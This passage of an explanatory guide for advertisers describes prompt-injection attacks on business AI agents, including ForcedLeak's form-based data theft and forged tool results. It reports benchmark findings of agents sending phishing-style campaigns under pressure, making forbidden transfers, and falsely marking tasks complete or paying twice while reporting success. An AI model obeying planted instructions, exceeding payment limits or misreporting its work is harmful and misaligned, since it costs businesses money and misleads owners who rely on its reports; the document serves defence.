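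The fix blocks this way of sending data out but doesn't stop an agent from following instructions in a form. An attacker might still get the agent to alter a record or give the employee a false summary. In August 2025, Salesforce also began requiring a person to confirm certain standard agent actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, according to its *Security Advisories*. That would limit some of the remaining damage, but it probably wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, because requesting an image isn't one of the listed actions.

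Many ad platforms let advertisers attach a contact form similar to Web-to-Lead to an ad. If the furniture shop's agent reads the entries, a stranger could submit one that tries to make the agent leak the names and phone numbers in the others.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Companies put Drift on their websites to chat with visitors, and many connected it to their Salesforce databases. Salesloft, which owns Drift, held the OAuth tokens for these connections. Anyone who broke into Drift's systems could therefore get access to hundreds of other companies' data.

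The security news site The Record reports that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it stored its code, from March to June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens. Google's threat intelligence team dates the data thefts to between 8 and 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves exported large volumes of records and then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

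One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. The intruder logged in to its Salesforce database late on 12 August and, over the next few days, counted the records, studied how the support team worked and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job 24 seconds later to hide the theft. The copied text included 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

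Salesloft cancelled the connections on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. The intruder had access for four and a half days before the export, so an alert on 12 August that Drift's token was in use from an unfamiliar address would have given Cloudflare time to cancel the token. An alert about the export would have come too late, as in the three-minute takeover of SmartSites's ad accounts.

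Okta, which sells sign-in software, escaped the theft. It had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses, so the stolen token didn't work from the thieves' computers. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the most important control but adds that many online services don't offer it. Okta's security chief says in CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* that setting it up can take days or weeks of testing.

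Zscaler, another security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. It planned to retire its Drift token by the end of August, so the token was still active when the thieves used it to copy customer data. An advertiser that stops using an agent should cancel the agent's token the same day, because uninstalling the software may leave the token valid.

Starting in late October 2025, thieves repeated the method with tokens stolen from Gainsight, another business application, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. In 2026, Salesforce was blocking connections from high-risk addresses and services that hide a user's location. That would probably have stopped some of the Drift thieves, who used the anonymity network Tor. It might not have protected Cloudflare, because its intruder got into Salesforce from two addresses belonging to ordinary cloud providers, Amazon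 and DigitalOcean.

In advertising, the nearest equivalent to Drift is a company that sells a connector and stores its customers' tokens. A thief who broke into such a company could copy data and also use many of the tokens to change budgets and ads.

### Which controls would have helped

| Control | ForcedLeak | Drift theft |
|---|---|---|
| A model that resists planted instructions | Stops the attack when the model resists | No effect |
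| An up-to-date list of permitted outgoing addresses | Blocks the image request | No effect |
| Tokens that work only from approved addresses | No effect | Blocks it, as at Okta |
| Tokens tied to one program | No effect | Probably blocks it |
| Cancelling unused tokens at once | No effect | Protects former customers such as Zscaler |
| Access to fewer records | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss |

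In the Drift theft, the thieves sent the tokens straight to Salesforce's API, which returned the records. A better model wouldn't have helped because no model handled the requests. ForcedLeak depended on the model acting on the planted text, so a model that ignored the text would have stopped the attack.

Outgoing-address lists also work only against ForcedLeak, because they control where an agent can send data, and the Drift thieves collected the data themselves. Restricting the addresses from which a token can be used works only against the Drift theft, because in ForcedLeak every request to the database came from Salesforce's own agent.

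Okta also recommends tying each token to the program that requested it, using a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession. The program must prove its identity with its own secret, so a copied token is useless on another computer. This method and the address restriction both rely on the thief working from somewhere else. The Drift thieves had been inside Drift's cloud systems, and someone able to run software there might have passed both checks.

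Narrower access is the only control in the table that helps in both cases. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which should not require permission to read every support case. A token without that permission would have left the thieves with much less to copy. PocketOS also needed a narrower token. The furniture shop could let its agent see how many leads each ad produced without giving it the leads' names and phone numbers.

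### How often the newest models follow planted instructions

In late 2026, the best models resist most planted instructions, but none resists all of them. The security company PromptArmor tested 22 models on realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks based on ones it had found in real products. The table shows results from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* for six of the models. The last column is calculated from those results.

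| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (percentage points) | Chance of at least one success in 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 | 52% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 | 91% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 | 96% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 | Over 99.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 | Over 99.9% |

PromptArmor sells AI security services and designed its attacks to defeat the strongest models, so an ordinary attacker would probably succeed less often. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. Newer models aren't always safer. Claude Fable 5.2 did no better than the older Claude Opus 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, against which 31.4 percent of attacks succeeded.

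OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Sol is in a similar range. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of attacks hidden in outside content, so 2.87 percent of the hidden attacks succeeded. The score for hidden attacks matters more for an advertising agent because it reads a lot of outside content.

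Developers' scores also depend on how good the test attacks are. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the commonly used tests had already become too easy to measure further progress in the company's latest models. OpenAI therefore trained another model to invent stronger attacks. A near-perfect score on an older test may be a poor guide to how a model would handle these stronger attacks.

Even a low rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

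chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose someone submits a planted instruction through the furniture shop's contact form once a day for 30 days. If the shop's agent runs on Gemini 4 Carbon and follows 2.4 percent of such instructions, the chance that it follows at least one is 1 − 0.976³⁰, or about 52 percent. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 10 percent, the chance is about 96 percent.

These results are probably too high if the attacker keeps using similar tricks, because a model that resists one will often resist the rest. VentureBeat reported older figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts near-certain success long before the 200th attempt, but the measured figure by then was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment,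 all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so the agent's setting can matter as much as its model.

An attacker can also try many businesses once each, and filling in the forms costs almost nothing. If 1,000 businesses use agents that follow 2.4 percent of planted instructions, an attacker who sends one entry to each can expect about 24 successes on average, even if the attempts aren't independent.

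A control outside the model can reduce the risk much further. If the shop's list of permitted addresses stops 99 of every 100 thefts that get past the model, each attempt has a 0.024 percent chance of success. Over 30 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 52 percent to about 0.7 percent. But this assumes that the list fails at random. Any attacker who knows about a lapsed domain on the list can get past it every time, which returns the risk to 52 percent.

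### The Agents Rule of Two

Because no model reliably resists planted instructions, Meta proposed restricting what an agent can do if it follows one. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

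An agent that needs all three properties should have a person approve its actions, or have some other reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", a similar combination that exposes an agent's user to data theft. The ForcedLeak agent had all three properties, since it read form entries, searched the customer database and could send a request to an outside server.

If the furniture shop's agent reads comments and contact forms, has access to customer lists and leads, and can edit campaigns and open web pages, the owner has to remove one of these three abilities or supervise the agent.

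She could remove the untrusted input by giving the agent only sales figures and her own requests. This is hard because even a report of the searches that led people to an ad contains words that strangers typed.

Hiding the customer lists is not enough to remove the agent's sensitive access. A live ad account with a payment card attached is itself a sensitive system, so an agent that reads comments and edits live campaigns still has all three properties. Meta's example of an agent without sensitive access works in a test environment. For the shop, this arrangement would suit an agent that researches competitors and has no connection to the ad account.

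The third possibility is to let the agent read everything but only draft changes, which the owner then approves. The agent must also have no way to send data out. Meta suggests letting it open only web addresses that come from a trusted source, never ones it has composed itself. That limit would have stopped ForcedLeak, where the agent composed the image's address. An advertising agent could also leak private data through the text or link of an ad it publishes. Drafting is probably the best choice for a small shop, whose owner can check a few changes a day.

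A larger advertiser could use separate reader and writer agents, which also satisfy Meta's later warning about write permissions. It could also change one agent's abilities partway through a session, which Meta allows if the change prevents an attack from succeeding. For example, the agent could read competitors' pages, then lose web access before opening the leads. It would also have to lose the ability to edit campaigns, because any instruction planted in those pages would still be in the text it was working from.

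The main objection to the rule is that an agent with only two of the properties can still do serious harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels every combination of two properties "Safe". PocketOS's agent is a counterexample, since it had sensitive access and the power to change things but read no planted instruction. The rule would also allow an agent that sets budgets from sales figures alone to run unsupervised, even without a spending cap. An agent that reads untrusted input and private data but can't act might still be led to report that a profitable campaign is wasting money, and the owner might then stop the campaign.

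Meta cautions in the text, though not in the diagram, that the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't cover agents' mistakes, excessive permissions or false information in an agent's answers. The rule also wouldn't have stopped the Drift thieves, who took the tokens and bypassed the agent.

The supervised option also has a weakness. Evoke Security (2025) objects that asking for confirmation "shifts the burden to the user", and Meta itself gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. The rule is still useful for its narrower purpose of keeping a planted instruction from causing the worst outcomes, such as the theft of a customer database.

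## Tests of AI agents entrusted with money and campaigns

An agent that ignores every planted instruction can still pay the same bill twice or accept an inflated price. Several research groups published tests of such errors in 2026. In the most direct test, the best models made no payment errors, while cheaper models from some of the same companies made many. None of the tests gave an agent control of a live ad account.

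### Agent Money Benchmark

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models a wallet and a few cents at a time to buy data from online sellers. The agents paid in USDC, a digital currency worth one dollar per coin, through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for each web request. Each model attempted 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions with live data. In one payment task, the client wanted the combined value of three companies and the profit or loss on three bets, and allowed 2.4 cents for data. The agent had to choose the sellers, stay within the budget and submit an expense report.

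Of the payment tasks, 27 mainly tested calculation and accounting, 27 tested buying within a budget, and 26 were adversarial, with dishonest sellers. Ordinary programs compared each payment with the seller's quote, the delivery and the expense report. A task had a money error if the agent made any payment or budget mistake, however small. The researchers separately counted a scam event each time an agent fell for a seller's trap, so an agent that accepted the wrong data could have a scam event without a money error.

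| Model | Payment tasks passed (of 80) | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Tasks with a money error | Average cost per payment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 25 | 0 | $1.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 | 0 | $1.15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 25 | 0 | $0.28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 26 | 0 | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 25 | 0 | $0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 20 | 4 | $1.97 |
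| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 16 | 10 | $0.13 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 12 | 19 | $0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 7 | 12 | $0.44 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 12 | 20 | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 9 | 28 | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 2 | 26 | $0.07 |

The cost column includes the price of running the model, and more expensive models didn't always make fewer errors. Claude Fable 5.1 cost the most and made money errors in four tasks. Gemini 4 Argon made none and cost about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which made money errors in 28 tasks.

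A model's maker is also a poor guide to how safely the model handles money. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Yet Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task, so a test without dishonest sellers would have made it look almost as reliable as Opus 5.5. An owner whose software switches to a cheaper model should therefore test the new model before letting it spend money.

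Each model attempted each task only once. Even with zero errors in 80 tasks, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an agent that did one such task a day would have about a two-in-three chance of making at least one error in a month.

### Repeat charges and inflated prices

Of the 141 scam events, 112 were repeat charges or prices above the seller's list price. Agents met a price above list 343 times and paid it 60 times (17.5 percent). They met repeat charges 108 times and paid 52 of them (48 percent). Inflated prices caused slightly more events because agents met them much more often, even though they refused them at a higher rate. Both scams probably succeed because they look like ordinary purchases. The amount fits the budget, and the agent sees the problem only if it checks the price list or its own receipts.

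Paying again can be cheaper than refusing. In the task with the 2.4-cent budget, a seller asked both Claude models to pay again for a company's filing data. Sonnet 5.5 paid the extra 0.1 cents and failed the task. Opus 5.5 refused, bought the data elsewhere for 1 cent and passed, spending 0.9 cents more in total than Sonnet. Sonnet's choice is defensible for a single purchase, but a seller who learns that an agent pays twice can keep asking, which is a good reason to count the second payment as an error.

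Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before each payment. An ordinary program can reject a charge for something the agent has already bought, or a quote above the list price. If both checks had worked perfectly, they would have stopped 112 of the 141 scam events. They wouldn't have caught a seller who charged the right price but delivered the wrong data. Of the 175 failed runs, 65 had another main cause, and 25 of those were wrong answers.

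The benchmark's overall measure of waste ranges from $21.00 of every $100 for Claude Fable 5.2 to $70.80 for GPT-6 Luna. It is less useful to an advertiser because it includes the cost of running the model and counts part of that cost as waste whenever a research answer is imperfect. Imperfect research answers account for $19.60 of Fable 5.2's $21.00. Advertisers usually spend far more on ads than on running an agent, so mistaken payments and budgets matter more to them.

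On one research question, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each spent 0.75 cents on the same hourly price data. GLM's answer scored 87 out of 100, but Luna's scored zero because its prices failed a required check.

BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, runs the service that connected the agents to the models, so it benefits if businesses let agents spend money. The results also don't show whether a model that is careless with a tenth of a cent would be equally careless with 5,000 dollars.

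### Pressure to send phishing-style emails

The pressure to do something harmful can also come from inside the business. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev et al., 2026) tested 14 models in eight areas of work, first alone and then with a simulated user who talked to the agent as it worked. In the marketing area, the agent runs email campaigns. One task pushes it to send people to an unapproved website that asks for their login details. Another uses an urgent sales target as a reason to skip a required security approval. The control task is a harmless internal announcement.

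The agents failed 2.2 percent of the marketing trials without an active user and 61.5 percent with one, the largest increase in any area. Across all eight areas, the failure rate rose from 26.9 to 41.1 percent.

The researchers don't report results for the control task separately, which makes the 61.5 percent hard to interpret. Assuming each task had the same number of trials, the agents failed about 92 percent of the harmful tasks if they always handled the announcement correctly, and about 42 percent if they always got it wrong. The control matters because an agent that refused every campaign would look safe on the harmful tasks but be useless to the business.

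Rates for individual models cover all eight areas together:

| Model | Failures without an active user | Failures with one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 25.7% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 31.4% | 79.3% |

Aleksandrov and colleagues ran the GPT-5 models with the least reasoning the API allowed, which may explain part of the models' poor results. In further runs on a smaller group of models without the GPT-5 family, the marketing failure rate was 42 percent. The test included none of today's leading models. The paper reports 1,960 trials in each setting, but 14 models, 35 tasks and five runs would give 2,450, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

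An advertising agent would face similar pressure if a manager behind on a target told it to promote an unapproved website. The email case is somewhat worse, because an email goes out immediately, while Meta reviews new ads before they run. A connector that accepts only approved web domains would block the campaign even if the manager persuaded the agent.

### A genuine seller that overcharges

In the Agent Money Benchmark, every price above list is a trap, so comparing each price with the list price catches them all. Real prices are harder to judge this way. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested whether a business that runs an agent can detect improper charges from its records. They simulated 20 kinds of fraud and misuse, using prices and failure rates from real transactions. In six of the 20, the seller's identity is genuine.

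Suppose a genuine seller lists a service at 10 cents but charges 13, which is 30 percent too much. The web domain is correct, the money goes to the right account, and the seller delivers the service. Identity checks pass because the seller is genuine, so the price is the only sign of the overcharge.

But 14.6 percent of the simulated honest purchases also cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price, and 4.8 percent cost more than 1.45 times. The researchers set their detectors to send no more than 10 percent of honest traffic for review, which put the price limit at 1.45 times the quote. The limit for a 10-cent service is therefore 14.5 cents, so the 13-cent charge passes. The detectors flagged only 3 percent of the overcharging cases, compared with 6.5 percent of the honest ones.

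The business could lower the limit to 1.15 times the quote. If 10 of every 1,000 purchases were overcharged by 30 percent, this limit would catch all 10, but it would also flag about 145 of the 990 legitimate purchases, so only about one flag in 15 would be correct.

Better evidence would help more than a stricter limit. Srivastava and Paul suggest using a reference price from outside the transaction, because a seller can't raise its advertised price for one agent without raising it for every buyer. If the checkout also recorded the agreed total before payment, the business could compare it with the final charge.

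Repeat payments were much easier to detect. The detectors caught every repeat payment that a seller provoked, and 410 of the 411 that agents made with no dishonest seller involved. They couldn't tell the two kinds apart, but a business would want its money back either way. This supports the advice to check receipts, provided that the records identify each intended purchase. Otherwise, one order paid for twice looks the same as two orders.

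Having a person check every payment is worthwhile only if the payments are large enough. It is easily worth reviewing a monthly advertising invoice, but usually not the charge for a single click. Srivastava and Paul assume that a review costs one dollar, 143 times their median payment of 0.7 cents. They estimate that the detectors cost more to run than the payments they protect until the median payment reaches about 5 cents.

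The evidence behind the simulation is thin. The real payments came from six agents, one of which made 81.6 percent of them. Each kind of fraud had only about 30 test cases, so the margin of error is about 19 percentage points.

### The same problem in ad traffic

Poor-quality ad traffic can have the same effect as an overcharge. Suppose the furniture shop buys 1,000 clicks from a genuine website at $1 each, and 231 come from bots or from people who tapped the ad by accident. The shop pays the right company the agreed price and gets the number of clicks it ordered, but only 769 could lead to a sale, so each useful click costs $1.30.

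Normal variation also hides this. If 2 percent of useful clicks lead to a sale, the shop would expect 20 sales from 1,000 useful clicks and about 15 from this batch. The total typically varies by four or five, so the shortfall could be chance. Over 10,000 clicks, the shop would expect 200 sales and get about 154, a gap well beyond the typical variation of 14. By then it has spent 2,310 dollars on worthless clicks, and it must still wait for customers who take longer to buy a sofa before it can trust the count.

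The shop's agent should therefore compare websites over thousands of clicks and use quicker signs, such as whether visitors look at a second page. An agent that judges a website by its price per click would probably favour bad traffic, because worthless clicks are cheap to produce.

### Whether any test covers changes to campaigns

*AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark closest to daily advertising work, tests only analysis. It gives agents 225 requests from real users of an advertising platform and nine tools, none of which can change a campaign. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model overall, answered 76.9 percent correctly in one attempt. Its accuracy was 96.8 percent on simple look-ups but 61.4 percent on the hardest requests, which combine several conditions and require judgment.

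Common errors included using the wrong dates, account or attribution window (the period after a click in which the platform credits a sale to the ad). A person might notice such an error in a report, but an agent with write access could act on it, as the furniture shop's agent did when it stopped a campaign before the sales had arrived.

Users may also miss an agent's mistakes. Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to improve a working agent until it answered 70 percent of the test requests correctly. By then, 88 percent of users' ratings were positive. The ratings covered different requests, so the gap only weakly suggests that people approve of some wrong answers.

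A few newer tests do have agents make changes. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) includes 21 marketing tasks, such as creating campaigns, in simulated business software. Two Claude Sonnet models passed all 21, and the weakest of the 16 models passed 13. But the marketing tasks have no checks for forbidden actions, so an agent might pass by creating the right campaign even if it also paused another one. In the other areas, 165 tasks had such checks, and agents broke a prohibition in 8.8 percent of trials.

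One of the payment tasks also shows why a test should examine the account and not just the agent's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a $15.50 checkout correctly, but ran the whole checkout again when the simulated user pressed it for more details. Its reply passed, and so did the checks on which tools it called and in what order. Only the customer's loyalty balance, 310 points instead of 155, revealed the second payment. An advertising agent could create a campaign twice and double the spending, while correctly telling the owner that the campaign is live.

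*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines slow feedback by having agents run a simulated online shop and set its ad bids and budgets once a week. An extra dollar of advertising returned only 53 cents within the period measured, but it also raised the shop's later position in search results. Agents given no long-term guidance spent about $50 on ads in 26 weeks and ended with a $7 loss. Agents told to tolerate early losses spent about $1,700 and made $1,913 after advertising costs. This was a single pair of runs in a market designed to reward patience, but it suggests that an owner should tell an agent how long to wait before judging a campaign.

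The same agents were inconsistent about an easier decision. Zeng and colleagues twice gave them a shop that was still advertising sold-out products. The agents paused all 15 listings in one run and none in the other. In a separate case, one agent asked another to pause 19 sold-out listings, and the second agent marked the job complete without pausing any. A program that compares ads with stock records would catch this error, which a summary of completed tasks would miss.

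Other simulations measure how well agents make business decisions. *AdCoEvo* (2026) has agents manage ads in a simulated auction and scores them on the value and cost of the sales they bring in, not on whether each change was authorised. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) scores decisions such as how to divide a bonus budget among a food delivery company's couriers. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored at least 95 out of 100 on only 34.8 percent of the tasks. An agent that is careful with payments, as Opus 5.5 was, isn't necessarily good at deciding where money should go.

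The best evidence on long unattended runs comes from simulated shops that agents operate for 365 days. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models, multiplying its starting money by about 14, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. An owner who judged an agent by its profits alone could therefore pick one that dishonest suppliers can easily cheat. Four models went bankrupt in some runs, and GPT-5.5 did so as early as day 17, before any sales revenue had arrived.

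An owner can limit the cost of testing an agent on her own account by giving it one new campaign with a fixed total budget and access to nothing else. For the furniture shop, the test should last at least a month, so that the agent has to make decisions before all the sales from its earlier decisions have come in. She could also mark a product as sold out, send the same supplier invoice twice, and then check the change history and the payments herself.

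## Checking each payment outside the model: ScopeGate and APort Vault

An ordinary program can catch many payment errors before any money moves. It compares the recipient with a list of approved ones and the amount with a limit, and blocks the payment if either check fails. Security researchers call this per-call authorization, which means checking each tool call and its actual values outside the model before the call runs. The program never reads the agent's conversation, so no message to the agent can exempt a payment from these checks.

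### What three agent toolkits leave unchecked

Developers usually build agents from ready-made code, and some of the most common code came without such a check in June 2026. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, of LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are acceptable.

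When a model requests a tool, LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the values the model supplied. LangChain usually checks that the values have the right form, such as a number for an amount, but $50,000 has the same form as $50. The Stripe toolkit lets a developer restrict which actions are available and what the key permits. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount and customer the model chose. Stripe may run further checks on its own servers, which Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine.

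An agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds could therefore become a confused deputy unless its developer adds a check. LangChain lets developers require a person's approval, but they have to set this up themselves. Mellafe Zuvic treats these defaults as design choices that leave developers to add the checks, rather than as security flaws.

He demonstrated the gap in a simulated shop, using a fixed tool call to redirect the shop's income to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code made the change. When he sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program he wrote to fill the gap, ScopeGate refused it and the shop's payout account stayed the same.

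### ScopeGate's five stages

ScopeGate's first stage, scope, refuses any requested tool that isn't on the operator's list. The authorization stage then compares values such as account numbers with lists of approved ones. This stage blocked the attempt to redirect income because the attacker's account wasn't on the list.

ScopeGate's money ceiling requires the amount to be an ordinary number between zero and the tool's limit. An early version refused only amounts greater than the limit, so it let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value that isn't greater than anything. The current version refuses any amount it can't confirm is in range.

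The next stage concerns idempotency, which means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Suppose the furniture shop's agent pays a supplier's $800 invoice, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it tries again. If both requests carry the same unique code, the payment service can recognise the repeat and pay only once. ScopeGate refuses a payment that needs such a code but lacks one.

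ScopeGate doesn't check for repeat payments, so the protection depends on the payment service and on the code staying the same. Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent may make a new plan after a timeout. It might split the payment in two or switch to another tool, and the new request may no longer carry the original code. The shop's software, not the agent, should therefore create the code from the invoice number.

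Finally, default deny means ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed every earlier stage. If ScopeGate itself hits an error, it also blocks the call.

These stages are only as trustworthy as the lists and limits they use. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no model may write or change any part of the policy, even in advance. Otherwise, a planted instruction that made the agent choose the wrong account could also get that account added to the approved list.

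None of 48 prepared attempts to get a forbidden call past ScopeGate succeeded. In a second test, another model, GLM-5.2, made 40 attempts and received the reason for each refusal. Twenty-nine of the attempts were valid but unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These samples are small, and one person wrote the program, the policy and the tests. Even if the ten legitimate calls were a random sample of everyday work, ScopeGate could be refusing up to 26 percent of such calls, at 95 percent confidence. By the same calculation, it could be allowing up to about 10 percent of unauthorised calls, and the 29 tested were hardly a random sample, since they all came from one model. The case for ScopeGate rests more on its simple logic than on these results.

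The check probably matters most for businesses that use cheap models. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that 12 low-cost models attempted the forbidden action 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 19 percent for 15 flagship models.

### A larger test with human attackers

Between March and August 2026, the company APort ran a public contest, with $6,500 in prizes, in which people tried to persuade an AI bank agent to send money where it shouldn't. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 of the contestants' attacks against 14 models in a simulated bank.

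The study compared two designs. In one, the bank carried out any transfer the model requested. In the other, a program first checked the transfer against an "agent passport", a file that lists what the agent may do. Everything else stayed the same, including the instructions to the model. The contest had five levels, each with its own policy.

| Level | Payments the policy allowed | Trials in which the model alone requested a payment |
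|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50,000, to anyone | 10.9% |
| 2 | Up to $2,500, to three approved recipients | 3.0% |
| 3 | Up to $500, to one approved recipient, with a daily cap | 0.1% |
| 4 | Up to $1,000, to one approved recipient, with caps and an audit code | 79.4% |
| 5 | None | 25.3% |

Level 1 had no forbidden recipients. At Levels 2 to 4, the models sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials (0.18 percent) without the check and in none of 69,297 trials with it. Some trials ran in only one design. In the 68,970 that ran in both, the models made 105 forbidden transfers without the check and none with it.

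At Level 5, money moved in 5,362 of 22,320 trials (24 percent) without the check and in none of 20,109 with it. The 24 percent is a poor measure of how easily people can trick a model, because the bank itself instructed the model to call the transfer tool and promised that a guard would stop the payment. The zero is unsurprising, since a passport that allows no payments blocks all of them unless the program is broken.

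The program checked 25,640 transfer requests and refused 187, so its result at Levels 2 to 4 didn't come from blocking everything. Of the refused requests, 148 named a forbidden recipient. Every request in the study came from an attack, so the results don't show how often the program would interfere with legitimate work.

A few people made most of the 140 forbidden transfers. Of the 790 contest sessions that attacked these levels, only 24 led to a forbidden transfer, and one of those accounted for 67. Counting sessions instead of trials, Uchibeke estimates that up to 0.38 percent of them could still contain an attack that gets past the check, which is more honest than reporting a rate of zero.

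Attacker messages containing a forged result from the bank's own recipient check caused 112 of the 140. Seven of the 14 models accepted the forgery at least once. It did not affect the program, which compared the actual recipient with the list. A business can protect other actions the same way, by having a program look up any important fact again just before the agent acts on it.

Five models made no forbidden transfers at Levels 2 to 4 even without the check. A business that chose one of those models and skipped the check would be relying on results from a few thousand attacks in one contest. No single attack worked on more than five models, so changing models may stop a known attack without giving much protection against the next one.

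Uchibeke founded APort, which sells this kind of check, but released the data so that others can count the transfers themselves. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds from the check, which nobody would notice in an agent that takes several seconds to answer.

Passing the check doesn't make a payment legitimate. At Level 4, the models requested a payment in about four trials out of five, nearly always to the approved recipient, and Uchibeke didn't judge whether those payments had a genuine purpose. A shop's program would let its agent pay a real supplier for goods that never arrived, unless the program also compared the invoice with the delivery records.

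### A policy for an ad account

The same kind of program can stand between an agent and an ad account. The furniture shop's owner might write this policy:

1. The agent may change budgets, but only in the Sofas, Beds and Tables campaigns.
2. No budget may move more than 20 percent from its level at midnight.
3. The three budgets together may not exceed $1,200 a day.
4. The agent may not add users, payees or payment methods.
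5. The program refuses everything else.

At the start of the day, the budgets are $400 for Sofas, $300 for Beds and $200 for Tables. The table shows what happens to three single calls and one series of calls, each starting from those budgets.

| What the agent tries to do | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raise Sofas to $4,000 | Refuse | The increase is 900 percent, and the total would be $4,500 |
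| Add an administrator | Refuse | Rule 4 forbids it |
| Lower Sofas to $320 after a week with few sales | Allow | The cut is exactly 20 percent |
| Raise Sofas by 10 percent at 9, 10 and 11 a.m. | Allow the first, refuse the rest | The second would bring the budget to $484, which is 21 percent above its midnight level |

The policy allows the cut to $320, but the cut is still harmful because the agent has again ignored the week or two that people take to choose a sofa. If each advertising dollar eventually brings in $5 of sales at a 40 percent margin, the cut saves $80 a day but loses $160 in margin, leaving the shop $80 a day worse off. The policy did not detect the mistake, but it reduced the damage, since without it the agent might have paused the campaign and cost the shop $400 a day.

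The program needs to record earlier changes to catch a series of increases like this one. If it compared each new budget only with the current one, it would allow all three increases of 10 percent, and the budget would reach $532 by 11 a.m. ScopeGate's money ceiling has this weakness because it checks one call at a time. The March version of the agent passport had it too. Uchibeke acknowledged that many small permitted transfers could add up to a forbidden total, and planned to add running totals.

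*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 on a purchase and $250 in a day. Three $90 purchases are each within the first limit, but their $270 total exceeds the second. Checking each purchase more accurately wouldn't help, because the problem is only visible in the total, so the paper proposes a separate check on the running total. Three of the four researchers work for a company in this business, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

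Slower changes can still get past the shop's policy. If the agent raises the Sofas budget by 20 percent every morning, the $1,200 ceiling stops it on the fourth day, when that budget would reach $829. But the policy would allow the agent to cut the budget by 20 percent every day, taking it from $400 to $43 in ten days. The owner should add a minimum for each campaign. With a floor of $250 for Sofas, the program would allow two cuts and refuse the third.

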